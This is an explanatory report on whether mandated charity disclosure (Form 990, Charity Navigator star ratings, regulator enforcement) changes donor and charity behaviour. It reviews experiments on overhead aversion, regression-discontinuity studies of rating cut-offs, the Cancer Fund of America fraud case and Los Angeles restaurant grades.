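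When there was no overhead, 73% of students chose charity: water. The share was 67% at 5% overhead, a drop that could be due to chance, and 49% at 50% overhead. When someone else had covered the 50%, it was 71%. Students in both 50% groups saw equally high costs, so the researchers rejected the explanation that overhead puts donors off because it suggests waste. They concluded that donors care about their personal impact.

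It was reasonable for students to avoid the 50% overhead, however, because the experiment deducted it from the donation, so charity: water would have received $50 instead of $100. A student who cared only about how much money reached people without clean water would also have avoided the charity, and would have chosen it again once someone else had paid the overhead. The laboratory result therefore fits a concern for impact at least as well as a dislike of overhead for its own sake. The fundraising letters are better evidence of that dislike, because the donor's $10,000 was worth the same to the project whether it was called seed money or overhead.

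Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* and replicated the laboratory finding of Gneezy and colleagues. *If Someone Else Pays for Overhead, Do Donors Still Care?*, an online experiment with non-students, also found that people avoided high overhead, but its results were mixed on whether having someone else pay for overhead helped.

A large trial in Germany contradicts the explanation more directly. For *What drives overhead aversion in charity?* (2023), Cagala, Rincke and Tuset Cueva worked with two Protestant church districts in Bavaria. Each year the districts wrote to all of their adult members, about 35,000 people in total, to ask for donations, mainly for repairs to church buildings. In 2016 the letters announced that fundraising costs had fallen. Some presented this as a sign that the district had become more efficient, and others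 emphasized that each donation would do more for the cause. On average, neither message significantly changed how many people gave or how much.

The effects differed between members. Among those the researchers expected to give at least the suggested sum anyway, the efficiency message raised giving by 21.1% and increased the share giving more than that sum from 28.5% to 42.7%. The impact message had no effect on this group, and it made less committed members less likely to give at all. Cagala and colleagues suggest that people with a long relationship with their church may think about its costs differently from students making a single choice. Their conclusions depend on members having understood the letters as intended. It is still unclear after both studies why donors dislike overhead, and the Bavarian result makes it unsafe to assume that good news about costs will raise donations everywhere.

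Some donors seem to give less only once overhead passes a certain level. *How High Is Too High?* randomly showed people an overhead ratio of 5%, 20%, 35% or 50%. Donations to human service charities dropped substantially at 35%, while donations to health care charities did not drop until 50%. If that is typical, a charity would gain much more by cutting its reported overhead from 36% to 34% than from 15% to 10%.

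### How many donors look anything up?

In all these experiments donors were given the information, whereas they have to look up a Form 990 themselves. Hope Consulting's *Money for Good* (2010) surveyed 4,000 Americans with household incomes above $80,000, a group that made about three quarters of all individual donations. Of the respondents, 85% said they paid close attention to performance, but only 35% had researched any gift in 2009, and about three quarters of those spent less than two hours on it.

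The donors in the sample who did research mostly wanted reassurance. 63% said their main purpose was to decide whether to give to a charity they already had in mind, and only 13% said it was to choose between charities. One focus group participant wanted to know that a charity could "hurdle the bar" and did not care by how much. Hope Consulting calculated that just 3% of all donors gave based on how a nonprofit performed compared with others.

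Only 35% of the sample had done any research. Of these, 25% said overhead was the most important thing they had looked for, which made it the most common answer, just ahead of the amount of good the organisation was doing, at 24%. People who put overhead first were therefore about 9% of the whole sample. The most popular source was the charity's own website, and only 10% of those who did research relied mainly on a site that covered many nonprofits.

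Even a small share of donations can be enough money to matter. GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of their results, used the raw survey data to estimate that donors who compared several organisations gave about $4.1 billion, at a time when individual Americans gave roughly $230 billion a year in total.

Later surveys give higher and lower figures, depending on the question. Gallup found in December 2015 that half of donors did some research before giving to an organisation. The 2015 edition of Money for Good had 3,000 respondents, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charities Would Raise Far More if They Knew Donors’ Motives, Study Finds* (2015). Only 9% compared nonprofits before giving, and 61% preferred well-known nonprofits to the most effective ones, according to The Nonprofit Marketing Blog's *how to shift giving new money for good* (2015).

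The newest figures come from a December 2025 survey of more than 1,500 American adults by Give.org, which itself evaluates charities. Its *2026 Donor Trust Report* (2026) found that 59% said they usually ask questions or look for information before they give. This is not good evidence that donors have become more diligent since 2010. The survey question covered all adults rather than the affluent, counted questions put to the person collecting the money, and asked about habits, which people tend to describe too favorably. The report also warns that some donors may not follow through.

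Among those who said they looked, 54% named the charity's website as an influence, 39% an outside monitoring organisation, 14% a government agency and 7% AI summaries, which the survey included for the first time. So about 23% of all adults say that a monitoring organisation influences them, and about 8% say that a government agency does. A donor can use Form 990 data through a monitoring organisation without seeing the form.

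*An Experimental Examination of US Individual Donors' Information Needs and Use* (2013) let donors choose what information to view on the internet and found that they were more likely to look up a nonprofit's goals, programs and outcomes than its finances. Their donations were also significantly correlated with this non-financial information. This counts against the idea that donors are obsessed with overhead, and suggests that they use it partly because it is often the only number available.

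### An easy number to judge

One explanation, from Caviola and colleagues' *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (2014), is that people give more weight to information they find easy to judge. An overhead of 5% clearly sounds better than 40%, but $3,000 to save a life means little to someone who has never seen another charity's figure. People shown a single charity gave more if its overhead was low "regardless of cost-effectiveness" (quoted in UK Fundraising's *Worth a read*, 2023). When they saw two charities side by side, they relied on cost-effectiveness. Spiteri (2022) found the same pattern with animal charities. Most donors see only one charity because they are answering a single appeal, and the return they could look up has a line for fundraising costs but no comparable measure of lives saved.

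The wording of a figure also affects how people react to it. In *Is “Overhead” A Tainted Word?*, people choosing between two organisations preferred the one with lower overhead. More chose the higher-overhead organisation when they read that the extra spending would build long-term capacity, and still more did when the description left out the word "overhead". Disclosure can itself raise overhead, because a charity has to pay someone to prepare its returns. *Compliance Spending Aversion* (Samahita and Lades, 2023) examines whether donors penalise that spending too, and its subtitle calls such aversion "an unintended consequence of charity regulation".

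Telling donors that their gifts will achieve more does not reliably raise more money. In the Bavarian trial, that message discouraged some of the less committed church members from giving. Cagala and colleagues explain that people who care mainly about the cause may give less once they hear that money from elsewhere is already helping it.

Low overhead is also not a good indicator of results. Meer reports that the charities GiveWell recommended had somewhat higher expense ratios than those it did not recommend, although he calls the comparison only suggestive. A ratio can still expose a sham charity that spends nearly everything on itself. For ordinary charities, the evidence is that donors seldom look for a cost figure but can react strongly when someone shows them one, and that it may lead them to give to the charity that does less good. The effect of disclosure on donors therefore depends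 largely on who takes the figure from the return and shows it to them.

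## Do watchdog ratings move donations, and do charities game them?

More American donors use Charity Navigator than any other charity evaluator, and 8.5 million people visited its site in 2019. Its star ratings affect donations. On the best available estimate, a charity that rises to three or four stars receives about 6% more in donations. Some charities adjust their reported costs to earn the extra star, and donors who see only the stars cannot tell these charities from ones that actually cut their costs.

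### From a tax return to a star

When Charity Navigator began publishing ratings in 2002, it calculated them entirely from Form 990. *The Effect of Peer Ratings on Nonprofit Contributions* (Pela, 2024) lists the seven measures behind the ratings. Four concerned costs: the shares of spending that went to programs, administration and fundraising, and the cost of raising a dollar. Two measured growth in revenue and in program spending, and one measured how long the charity could survive on its savings. A charity could earn up to 10 points on each measure, and Charity Navigator later added 30 to every total so that the maximum was 100. A score of 90 or more earned four stars, 80 to 90 three, 70 to 80 two, and 55 to 70 one.

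The standards varied by field. Mayo (2021), in *Navigating the Notches*, gives the example of food banks, which needed a program ratio of 92% for full marks, while museums needed only 83%. In September 2011 Charity Navigator added a second score, for accountability and transparency. Every charity started with 100 points and lost some for each failing, such as 15 for having fewer than five independent board members, 4 for having no whistleblower policy and 3 for not posting its latest Form 990 online. A formula then combined the financial score F with the accountability score A:

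overall score = 100 − √( [ (100 − F)² + (100 − A)² ] / 2 )

The formula favours charities that do well on both scores. Suppose a charity scores 85 for finances and 97 for accountability, and spends 15.2% of its budget on administration. Its plain average is 91, but the formula gives it 89.2, which is worth three stars. Most types of charity needed to spend less than 15% on administration for the full 10 points, and a slightly higher figure earned 7.5. If the charity reports 14.8% instead, its financial score rises to 87.5 and its overall score to 90.9, which earns the fourth star. On a budget of $1 million, it only has to move $4,000 from administration to programs.

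Charity Navigator rated only charities that had reported at least 1% of their spending as fundraising and at least 1% as administration for three years. This excluded the least plausible returns, those that reported zero for either. But its rating formula could not correct for costs that a charity had put under the wrong heading.

In June 2013 the heads of three watchdogs, Charity Navigator, GuideStar and the BBB Wise Giving Alliance, wrote an open letter to American donors, *The Overhead Myth* (Berger, Harold and Taylor, 2013). They said that overhead is a poor measure of a charity's performance, although an extreme ratio can still matter for accountability. Charity Navigator nevertheless kept the administrative and fundraising percentages in its score until September 2023. By then it had rated 209,503 charities (Charity Navigator, 2023). A few years earlier it had rated about 9,000 a year.

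The rating now combines 49 metrics in four groups, which Charity Navigator calls beacons: Accountability & Finance, Impact & Measurement, Leadership & Planning, and Culture & Compensation. Each group's weight depends on which groups a charity has scores for (Charity Navigator, *My Charity's Rating*). The financial metrics still come from Form 990, but charities supply much of the rest themselves. Under the *Spring 2026 Rating Methodology Update* (2026), Charity Navigator now scores the quality of charities' answers about planning and feedback, where it previously gave credit just for answering. The update also introduced a tool for reporting results, in which charities label each figure as a guess, an estimate or a direct measurement. Charity Navigator staff review these reports and may suggest improvements.

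### Comparing charities on either side of 90

In one recent giving season, four-star charities received nine times as much through Charity Navigator's site as two-star charities, Charity Navigator reports. This says little about the effect of the stars, because a well-run charity may attract both more stars and more donations. Regression discontinuity avoids much of this problem by comparing organisations just above and just below the score at which the rating changes. At the four-star cut-off it works like this:

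1. Take the charities with scores near 90, say from 88 to 92.
2. On each side of 90, fit a line that relates donations to the score. Donations may rise gradually with the score because better-run charities score higher, and the slopes of the lines allow for that.
3. Extend both lines to exactly 90. If the line from below reaches $1 million and the line from above reaches $1.05 million, the estimated effect of the fourth star is 5%.
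4. Check that nothing else jumps at 90. Charities on the two sides should have had similar budgets and donations in earlier years, and there should be about as many just above the cut-off as just below it.

Researchers usually fit both lines with one equation:

ln(donations) = a + b·D + c·(score − 90) + d·D·(score − 90)

Here D is 1 for charities that score at least 90 and 0 for the others, so b measures the jump at the cut-off. The method relies on it being a matter of chance whether a charity scores 89.9 or 90.1. It estimates the effect only for charities near the cut-off, and the effect may be different for a charity that scores 97.

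In *Charity Ratings*, Yörük (2016) applied the method to about 5,400 charities that Charity Navigator rated between 2007 and 2010. An extra star generally had a minor and often statistically insignificant effect on donations, but it raised donations to relatively small charities by 19.5%. "Small" meant less than $8.5 million in assets and relatively low fundraising expenses, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. A large effect in one subgroup, after a weak result overall, needs confirmation from other data, though it makes sense that a rating would matter more for a charity that most donors have never heard of.

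Earlier studies with simpler methods had conflicting results. *The role of rating agencies in the market for charitable contributions* (Gordon, Knock and Neely, 2009) studied 405 charities and found that donations rose after upgrades and fell after downgrades, even after controlling for an efficiency ratio that donors could have calculated from the return. Yörük gives the study's estimate as 39% per star, which is probably far too high because, as Pela notes, the study did not control for lasting differences between charities.

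Prakash and Szper (2011), in *Charity Watchdogs and the Limits of Information-Based Regulation*, found that changes in ratings tended not to affect donations to 90 nonprofits in Washington State. Managers at ten of these charities told them that donors relied more on familiarity, word of mouth and a charity's visibility in the community. A sample of 90 could easily miss an effect of 5% or so, because a single charity's donations often change by more than that from year to year.

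### The pile-up above the cut-off

Mayo's data for 2002 to 2019 include 6,697 ratings with scores between 89 and 90, and 7,644 with scores between 90 and 91, which is 14% more. This bunching, a pile-up of organisations just on the favourable side of a cut-off, suggests that some charities were aiming for 90.

Bunching can make a regression discontinuity estimate exaggerate the effect of a star. Suppose there are 100 charities just below the cut-off and 100 just above. On each side, ten have skilled managers and raise $2 million each, while the other 90 raise $1 million each. Average donations are $1.1 million on both sides, and donors ignore the stars. The ten skilled managers below the cut-off then adjust their figures to cross it. The 90 charities still below the cut-off raise an average of $1 million, and the 110 above it raise an average of $1.18 million. A researcher comparing the two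 groups would wrongly conclude that the star raised donations by 18%.

Mayo therefore looked for stars that charities had gained without trying. In June 2016 Charity Navigator began averaging most of its cost measures over three years and added a measure of debt. The new method immediately changed the ratings of about 27% of charities, with 19% gaining a star and 8% losing one. Charities had already filed the returns used in the averages, so they could not have adjusted them in response.

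Charities that the new method raised from three stars to four then received about 6% more in donations than those that stayed at three. Mayo reports that Yörük's estimate for the same step was 14.5% and attributes the difference to manipulation of the kind in the example. A rise from two stars to three also increased donations by about 6%, according to Mayo's 2023 summary for The Conversation (the 2021 draft had 8%), while a rise from one star to two did not increase them.

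This design may be flawed because averaging raises the ratings of charities whose latest year was unusually poor, and their donations might have recovered without the extra star. But averaging should also have lowered the ratings of charities whose latest year was unusually good, and if donations were only returning to normal, those charities' donations should have fallen. Mayo found no significant fall among charities that lost a star, which makes this explanation less likely.

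### Who gains, and who loses

Mayo's account of whether small or large charities gain more has changed, so summaries of the work disagree. The 2021 draft put the gain from a fourth star at 11% for charities with net assets below $1 million, 9% for those above $57 million and 5% for those in between. In The Conversation, Mayo wrote that charities with more than $5.6 million gained more than average, at 9% for a fourth star and 12% for a third. The abstract of the published paper, *Navigating the Notches* (2025), gives only the overall 6% and does not mention size.

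Mayo most recently reported that larger charities gain more, contrary to Yörük's finding, so summaries that still say small charities gain most are out of date. Neither pattern is well established. Even in the 2021 draft, the small charities' lead over the middle group could have been due to chance, so the overall 6% is the more reliable figure.

The evidence that downgrades don't reduce donations is also weaker than it appears. For a fall from four stars to three, Mayo's estimate is close to zero and just precise enough to rule out a loss as large as the 6% gain. For a fall from three stars to two, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of that size. Mayo suggests that existing donors, once satisfied with a charity, do not check its rating again.

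A bad first rating seems to reduce donations to a charity. *Does the introduction of ratings reduce giving?* (Grant, 2021) used the random order in which Charity Navigator first rated charities to estimate the effect of having any rating. Donations fell by 5% to 9% on average. One-star charities lost 12% to 14%, while four-star charities lost nothing. *Multiple Information Signals in the Market for Charitable Donations* (Harris and Neely, 2016) found that rated nonprofits received more donations than unrated ones, but watchdogs mostly chose large charities to rate, so Grant's estimate is better evidence of what a rating does.

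### Real savings or relabelled costs?

To measure how far charities had moved their scores, Mayo fitted a smooth curve to the number of charities at each score away from the four-star cut-off of 90, then compared the curve with the actual numbers near the cut-off. Charities near the cut-off scored about two points higher than the curve implied. To gain that much only by cutting administrative spending, they would have had to halve it.

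The bunching was strong among food banks, housing charities and human service charities, which offer similar services and compete for donors, and absent in medicine and the arts. It became less pronounced when the rating method changed in 2016, then grew sharper again as charities learned the new rules. Bunching at 90 also appeared in the financial scores but not in the accountability scores, where many charities stayed at 89 even though adopting another recommended policy would have raised their scores by a few points.

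A pile-up alone cannot show whether charities cut their costs or relabelled them. One of Mayo's tests uses wages, which charities have little reason to misstate. Suppose wages are 50% of total spending and 60% of program spending at a typical unrated charity. At a similar rated charity where wages are also 50% of total spending, they should be about 60% of program spending. If the rated charity reports wages as 55% of program spending, its program spending looks too large, perhaps because it has moved office costs into programs.

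About 19% of rated charities fell more than one standard deviation below the expected figure, compared with 16% in a normal distribution. The excess is small, and it depends on the assumption that rated and unrated charities have the same true program ratios. A charity that cut its office costs and immediately spent the savings on programs would look the same as one that had only relabeled its expenses. Mayo also followed charities after their first rating, and the change in their wage figures was too small to distinguish from chance.

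The other test examines returns whose totals do not match their own line items. Charities that understated their total expenses or overstated their total revenue bunched strongly at 90. When Mayo recalculated their scores with the correct totals, the bunching moved to just below 90, and some four-star charities dropped to three stars. These errors account for at least 2% of the bunching between 2017 and 2019. Most were tiny, with expenses understated by an average of only $22. Many may have been innocent, although innocent errors should be as common just below the cut-off as just above it.

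Mayo concludes that charities made some real savings and misreported some costs, but that misreporting was not widespread. Some of the relabelling may be legal, since the rules give charities discretion over how to classify the cost of a mailing that both informs and asks for money. In *Charitable ratings and financial reporting quality*, Ling and Neely (2013) found that highly rated human service charities were more likely than others to underreport fundraising costs and overstate their program ratios. It is therefore fairly clear that misreporting tends to make charities look more efficient, but nobody has a good estimate of what share of the bunching comes from false figures.

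Charities also cluster just above a cut-off that no watchdog set. Homonoff, Spreen and St. Clair (2019), in *Balance Sheet Insolvency and Contribution Revenue in Public Charities*, found more charities than expected reporting net assets just above zero, the line between solvency and insolvency. The pattern was stronger among charities that relied more on donations. Charities that inflated their assets to cross the line received more in donations than those that reported negative net assets.

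Star ratings probably encourage more manipulation near the cut-offs than a plain score would. In Mayo's data, an extra star was associated with nearly 8% more in donations, compared with only 0.8% for an extra point that left the star rating unchanged. A charity at 89, one point short of another star, therefore has a strong reason to raise its score, whether by saving money or by relabelling costs, while a charity at 82 has little. If donors saw only the score out of 100, more charities would have a reason to improve, though usually a weak one.

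### When a neighbour gets a star

A charity's rating may also affect donations to similar charities. Grant and Potoski's *Collective reputations* studied 3,120 charities between 1993 and 2008 and found that donations to a charity rose and fell with the published ratings of its peers. This should happen if a good rating improves the reputation of the whole field. If donors were instead choosing between similar charities, a higher rating for one should reduce donations to the others. According to Pela, Grant and Potoski attributed the relationship to charities raising more money themselves when their peers earned higher ratings.

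Pela found the opposite with a regression discontinuity study of 448 charities, grouped by city and type of work. Donations to a charity were lower when a peer had narrowly reached three or four stars than when the peer had narrowly missed. But the study failed one of the checks on its method, because the charities' fundraising spending in the previous year also jumped at the cut-off, and a peer's later star could not have caused that. The two groups of charities must already have differed, so Pela does not treat the result as proof of cause and effect, and the effect of ratings on a charity's peers remains uncertain.

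### What the watchdog does not check

Charity Navigator largely solves the problem of donors not reading Form 990s. Donors who would never open one can compare charities in seconds, and enough of them do so to give a charity's managers a reason to care. Charity Navigator also shows how a charity compares with others in its field, which no single return does.

A rating does not make the underlying figures more accurate. To check a charity's claim that its director spent 70% of the week on programs, someone would need time sheets or interviews, and Charity Navigator could not collect these for 200,000 charities. In *Tangle Podcast Interview* (January 2026), the head of CharityWatch, a smaller rival, warned donors against automated ratings and argued for deeper analysis. Such analysis costs far more per charity, so a watchdog that does it can cover far fewer charities. Ratings of AI developers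 based on their own published documents face the same trade-off between depth and coverage.

Charity Navigator relied partly on accountants to verify charities' figures. Under the method that began in 2011, a charity lost 15 points if no independent accountant had prepared or reviewed its financial statements. But audits detect missing costs better than misallocated ones, and the hypothetical charity gained its fourth star by misallocating a cost. An honest charity with the same finances would report 15.2% for administration and keep three stars, so donors who followed the ratings would favour the charity that misallocated the $4,000.

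## Did disclosure help regulators, and did it change how charities spend?

Regulators have used charities' returns mainly as evidence against organisations they already suspected. They examine so few returns that these checks are unlikely to catch a false figure. Charities reported lower overhead over time, but it is unclear how much of the fall was a real change in spending. Most of the fall came before donors could easily look up the figures.

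### Who can act on a false return?

The IRS can examine a charity's return, fine the charity and revoke its tax exemption, even retroactively. State attorneys general, and in some states other officials, can sue a charity or ban it from raising money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has narrower powers. It can act only against organisations that operate for their own or their members' profit, and it cannot bring criminal charges, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$187-Million Fraud Case Puts Charities on the Defensive* (2015).

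In the year to September 2025 the IRS examined 889 returns in the main Form 990 series, according to its *Data Book, 2025* (2026). Exempt organisations filed about 1.8 million returns that year, so the examination rate was roughly one in 2,000. The true rate for the main series is somewhat higher, because the 1.8 million includes several other forms.

Examinations used to be more common. MinistryWatch's *Data Book Brief* reports 1,343 for 2022 and 666 for 2024. The yearly changes in *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, imply that examinations fell by about three quarters between 2016 and 2024, then rose by a third in 2025. The firm links that rise to the administration's announced focus on tax-exempt groups, which seems to have shifted towards left-leaning organisations and those formed by political adversaries. If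 politics explains the rise, more examinations may not make overhead figures more accurate.

The IRS penalises charities that fail to file. In 2025 it imposed 56,769 daily penalties on exempt organisations and trusts for missing returns, and cancelled 35,404. Its penalty table has no line for misallocated expenses, so there is no official figure for how often a charity is penalised for reporting an administrative salary as a program expense. A tax agency has little reason to look for this because it rarely changes the charity's tax bill, which is usually zero.

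Outsiders also cannot learn what an IRS examination of a charity found. *America's Worst Charities*, a 2013 newspaper series by Hundley and Taggart, describes Kids Wish Network, a Florida charity that raised money in the name of dying children. It paid companies owned by its founder and waited four years to report the payments. It amended its returns only after an employee took her concerns to the board. The charity fired her immediately, although it said it had already been preparing to dismiss her. It blamed the omissions on its former accountants. The founder told the reporters that a recent IRS audit had found nothing improper. An IRS spokesman said federal law prevented the agency from commenting.

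### Cancer Fund of America

James Reynolds Sr. started Cancer Fund of America in 1987, and three more cancer charities later grew out of it. Much of what was wrong with Cancer Fund was visible in public records. Over ten years, professional fundraisers collected $98.0 million in its name and kept $80.4 million, according to *Worst American Charities 2013* (Tampa Bay Times and The Center for Investigative Reporting, 2013). The charity spent $0.9 million on direct cash aid. According to CharityWatch, charities must report relationships and deals between insiders on Form 990, so a reader could also have noticed the family connections.

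Some people did notice Cancer Fund's problems. CharityWatch gave it an F for many years. Between 1991 and 2007, six states took action against it over matters such as a weak board, the value it put on donated goods and false descriptions of its programs. Geoff Peters, a direct-marketing executive, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he and almost everyone in the industry who was paying attention had known about Cancer Fund for probably 25 years. But few insiders report such charities. An official in South Carolina said that when her office asked charities to name others that were breaking the rules, they refused "99.9 percent of the time".

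Many of the donors were unlikely to read a return. Between 2008 and 2011, telemarketers persuaded one 72-year-old woman with dementia to give nearly $15,000 to several charities, including Cancer Fund.

The returns also made Cancer Fund look better than it was because of how it reported gifts in kind, which are donated goods such as medicines. A charity can help pay to ship medicines to a poor country, record their full value as a donation, and record the same value as program spending when they leave. The charity spends little money but appears to receive more and do more, and its fundraising costs look small by comparison. Hundley and Taggart report that accounting rules let several charities share the cost of one shipment and each claim its entire value. The finance chief of another cancer charity told them that a consultant had recommended such shipments as "a way to make our 990 (IRS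 filing) look better".

A declaration in the FTC's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2015) gives combined figures for Cancer Fund and its fundraising arm, Cancer Support Services:

| 2008 to 2012 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Money from donors | $75.8 million |
| Total contributions, including donated goods | $149.7 million |
| Reported program spending | $89.9 million |
| Reported fundraising costs | $57.1 million |
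| Spending on cash and goods for people and organisations in the US | $2.1 million |

The two groups reported more program spending than donors had given them in money. Their fundraising costs were 75% of the money they raised, but only 38% of total contributions including donated goods. Several watchdogs set the acceptable limit at 35%, so counting the goods made an extreme figure look only slightly high. The return did not show how few people the charity helped. Investigators learned that from a list of 113 people who had received cash in five years, which Cancer Fund had to give the FTC.

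In May 2015 the FTC, all 50 states and the District of Columbia sued the four charities and the people who ran them. The plaintiffs alleged that the charities had taken more than $187 million from donors between 2008 and 2012, and that most of it had gone to the operators, their families and friends, and fundraisers. The operators allegedly spent donations on cars, luxury cruises, college tuition and dating site memberships. According to the FTC, the charities hid their costs from donors and regulators by reporting more than $223 million in gifts in kind that they were only passing along. Thirty-five states alleged that the charities had filed false financial statements with state regulators.

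All the defendants settled, so the allegations never went to trial. The settlements closed the four charities and barred their leaders from running others. In March 2016, the FTC announced a $75.8 million judgment against Reynolds and two of the charities, but agreed to suspend it for him once he surrendered certain assets. His son had to pay $75,000 of a $65.6 million judgment, and his former wife paid nothing.

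The public record does not make clear what finally prompted the case. Cancer Fund answered the FTC's written questions in March 2013 and the newspaper series began that June, so the articles did not start the investigation, though they may have added pressure. The clearest difference from earlier attempts is that every state acted together with a federal agency, instead of one state acting alone while the charity kept raising money in the others. A former head of New York's charities bureau told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the FTC had filled a "vacuum" left by the IRS.

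Disclosure did not stop Cancer Fund, which had operated for 28 years when it was sued. For much of that time, its returns contained both the warning signs and the inflated figures that obscured them. The returns helped regulators mainly later, when investigators could compare them with what the charity was legally compelled to reveal. Additional investigators would have helped more than additional readers of the returns. As the South Carolina official said of her office, "If we had a whole bunch of people, we'd be tearing it up."

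### What reporters did with the returns

The strongest defence of charity disclosure is that it allowed people outside government to investigate. Hundley and Taggart began with about 1.6 million tax-exempt organisations and used GuideStar data to narrow these to about 5,800 charities that reported paying professional fundraisers. California, Florida and New York require charities to disclose the results of individual fundraising campaigns, and Hundley and Taggart used those records to find charities that consistently kept less than a third of what donors gave. They then used ten years of tax filings to rank the 50 that had paid their fundraisers the most.

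Those 50 charities had raised $1.35 billion over a decade, paid nearly $1 billion of it to fundraisers, and spent less than 4% on direct cash aid. The reporters left donated goods out of their measure of aid because charities can easily manipulate the value, so the method Cancer Fund had used to look efficient could not distort their ranking. But some returns were missing or contained obvious errors, and some charities had hidden fundraising costs under other headings.

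The reporters also requested records from state regulators and built the first national database of disciplinary actions against charities and their fundraisers, with about 8,000 entries. States had already disciplined 39 of the 50 charities, some as many as seven times. Before this, a regulator or donor in one state could not easily find out what other states had done. CJR's *Fifty worst charities* (2013) praised the project because other journalists could use its data for their own stories.

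Reporters have sometimes made charities reconsider their figures without any help from a regulator. Scripps Howard found that 48 of Goodwill Industries' 127 major affiliates had reported raising $387 million with no fundraising costs. After learning of this, Goodwill's chief executive said the charity would rethink how it calculated overhead, Snyder reports. Changing that calculation would not necessarily change how Goodwill spent its money.

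The research on misreporting, star ratings and overhead also depends heavily on Form 990. If filing were voluntary, the charities with the most to hide would be the least likely to file, and researchers would mostly be studying the honest ones. Mandatory filing can be useful even if few people read the forms, because a few reporters or academics who know the form's weaknesses can learn more from a decade of returns than millions of donors can from glancing at one.

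### The starvation cycle

Even without any investigation, disclosure could also lead charities to spend differently because they expect funders to look at their figures. Researchers have worried since 2004 that this does harm, and Gregory and Howard popularised the concern in 2009 as the "nonprofit starvation cycle".

Suppose five charities each spend 25% of their budgets on overhead, and the foundation that funds them prefers low overhead, as many donors do. One charity lowers its figure to 15% by dismissing its bookkeeper or counting her salary as program spending. The average falls to 23%, and the foundation makes that its limit. The other four charities are now over the limit although they haven't changed, so they also cut their overhead or relabel it. Once they all report 20% or less, a charity at 23% looks wasteful, and the foundation lowers its limit again.

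Lecy and Searing compare this to a price war. Even false figures can do damage, because an honest charity has to compete with the overhead its rivals report. A charity that cuts its overhead may lose the accountants, training and computer systems it needs to run its programs well. If it relabels the costs instead, it keeps these resources but makes it harder for other charities to report their true overhead.

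Lecy and Searing tested the theory's prediction that overhead would fall, using a large IRS sample of returns for 1985 to 2007. Average reported overhead fell from 20.9% to 18.3% of spending, a difference of $26,000 a year for a charity with a budget of $1 million. Administrative costs fell from 19.1% to 15.3%, while fundraising costs rose from 1.8% to 3%.

The sample contains too many large organisations to represent all charities, and its composition changed over the years. Lecy and Searing therefore also compared organisations of similar size in 1998 and 2003, using a database of all returns filed by charities. Reported overhead had fallen among those with more than $100,000 in revenue, so changes in the sample do not explain the whole decline.

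The timing of the decline in reported overhead fits less well with the idea that public disclosure caused it. Lecy and Searing estimate that, after allowing for charities' size and field, overhead was already 1.9 points below its 1985 level by 1993, three years before GuideStar was founded and nine years before Charity Navigator. It reached its lowest level in 2003, 3.0 points below 1985, and by 2007 the gap had narrowed to 2.5 points. Foundations and government agencies could ask for a charity's accounts long before the returns went online, so funders may still have driven the decline. But the decline did not speed up when the figures became easy for the public to find.

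Lecy and Searing say they cannot tell how much of the decline came from real cuts and how much from changes in reporting, but they assume it was some of both. Their data on types of expense provide some evidence, because a charity's total wage bill does not depend on how it divides wages between programs and administration. Wages for ordinary staff and fees for outside professionals, such as accountants and lawyers, both shrank as a share of total spending, while executives' pay grew. So charities did change how they spent money. But the staff wages include those of people who ran programs, and charities may have hired their own accountants instead of paying outside firms, so these changes do not show that charities underfunded their administration.

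It is also uncertain how much harm the decline did. Lecy and Searing cite research that charities with the lowest administrative costs are more vulnerable to financial shocks, but they do not know what a cut of $26,000 meant for a typical charity. The starvation cycle plausibly explains how an accurate disclosure rule could make charities worse. The falling figures are consistent with it but do not prove that it happened.

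### Stricter state rules

The evidence is better that enforceable rules change what charities do. Desai and Yetman (2005), in *Constraining Managers without Owners*, scored each state's legal and reporting rules for nonprofits and compared the scores with nonprofits' behavior. In states with stronger rules against insiders taking a nonprofit's profits, nonprofits spent more on charitable purposes and foundations paid out more. In states with stricter reporting requirements, insiders received less pay.

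These are correlations, and states with strict rules may differ in other ways that affect charities. Some of the extra charitable spending could also be overhead that charities relabelled. Relabelling is less likely to explain the results on pay and foundation payouts, since neither depends on how a charity divides a salary between programs and administration. Lecy and Searing also cite a 2011 study by Calabrese, which found that the threat of detection by attorneys general or potential donors strongly affected whether nonprofits used the proper accounting format.

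The link between reporting rules and lower pay is the most direct evidence that disclosure changed charities' conduct. However, the published version of the study, *Constraining Managers without Owners* (Desai and Yetman, 2015), attributes the lower pay, along with higher charitable spending and foundation payouts, to provisions for "detecting and punishing managerial misbehavior", which cover much more than a duty to publish.

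## Where else has mandated disclosure changed behaviour, and why there?

As with charities, disclosure rules in other fields have usually changed the published figures more than the conduct behind them. The clearest exception is American mining, where injuries fell after some mine owners had to include their safety records in their financial reports. Los Angeles's restaurant grades are the most famous success, but the evidence that they worked is weaker than it was ten years ago.

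### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had inspected its restaurants for years before it made them display the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera film of dirty kitchens. The county voted for grade cards a month later and began issuing them in January 1998, so restaurants had little time to prepare. Jin and Leslie used this sudden change to measure what the cards did in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). They followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 and reported three results.

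1. Inspection scores rose by 5.3% where restaurants had to post the card. The raw average rose much more, from about 75 points to about 90, but most of that came from changes in how the county calculated scores.
2. Customers began to respond to hygiene. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its score. Afterwards revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C.
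3. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

The third result was essential to the argument because scores could have risen if inspectors had become more lenient. Jin and Leslie used the hospital figures to show that kitchens had really become cleaner. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators often cited the fall in illness when debating them.

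Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the hospital result with 26 years of records instead of five. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s, apparently because of contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Illness was already falling before the first grade card went up, and it also fell in places that had not changed their rules. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell 20% in Los Angeles County and 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

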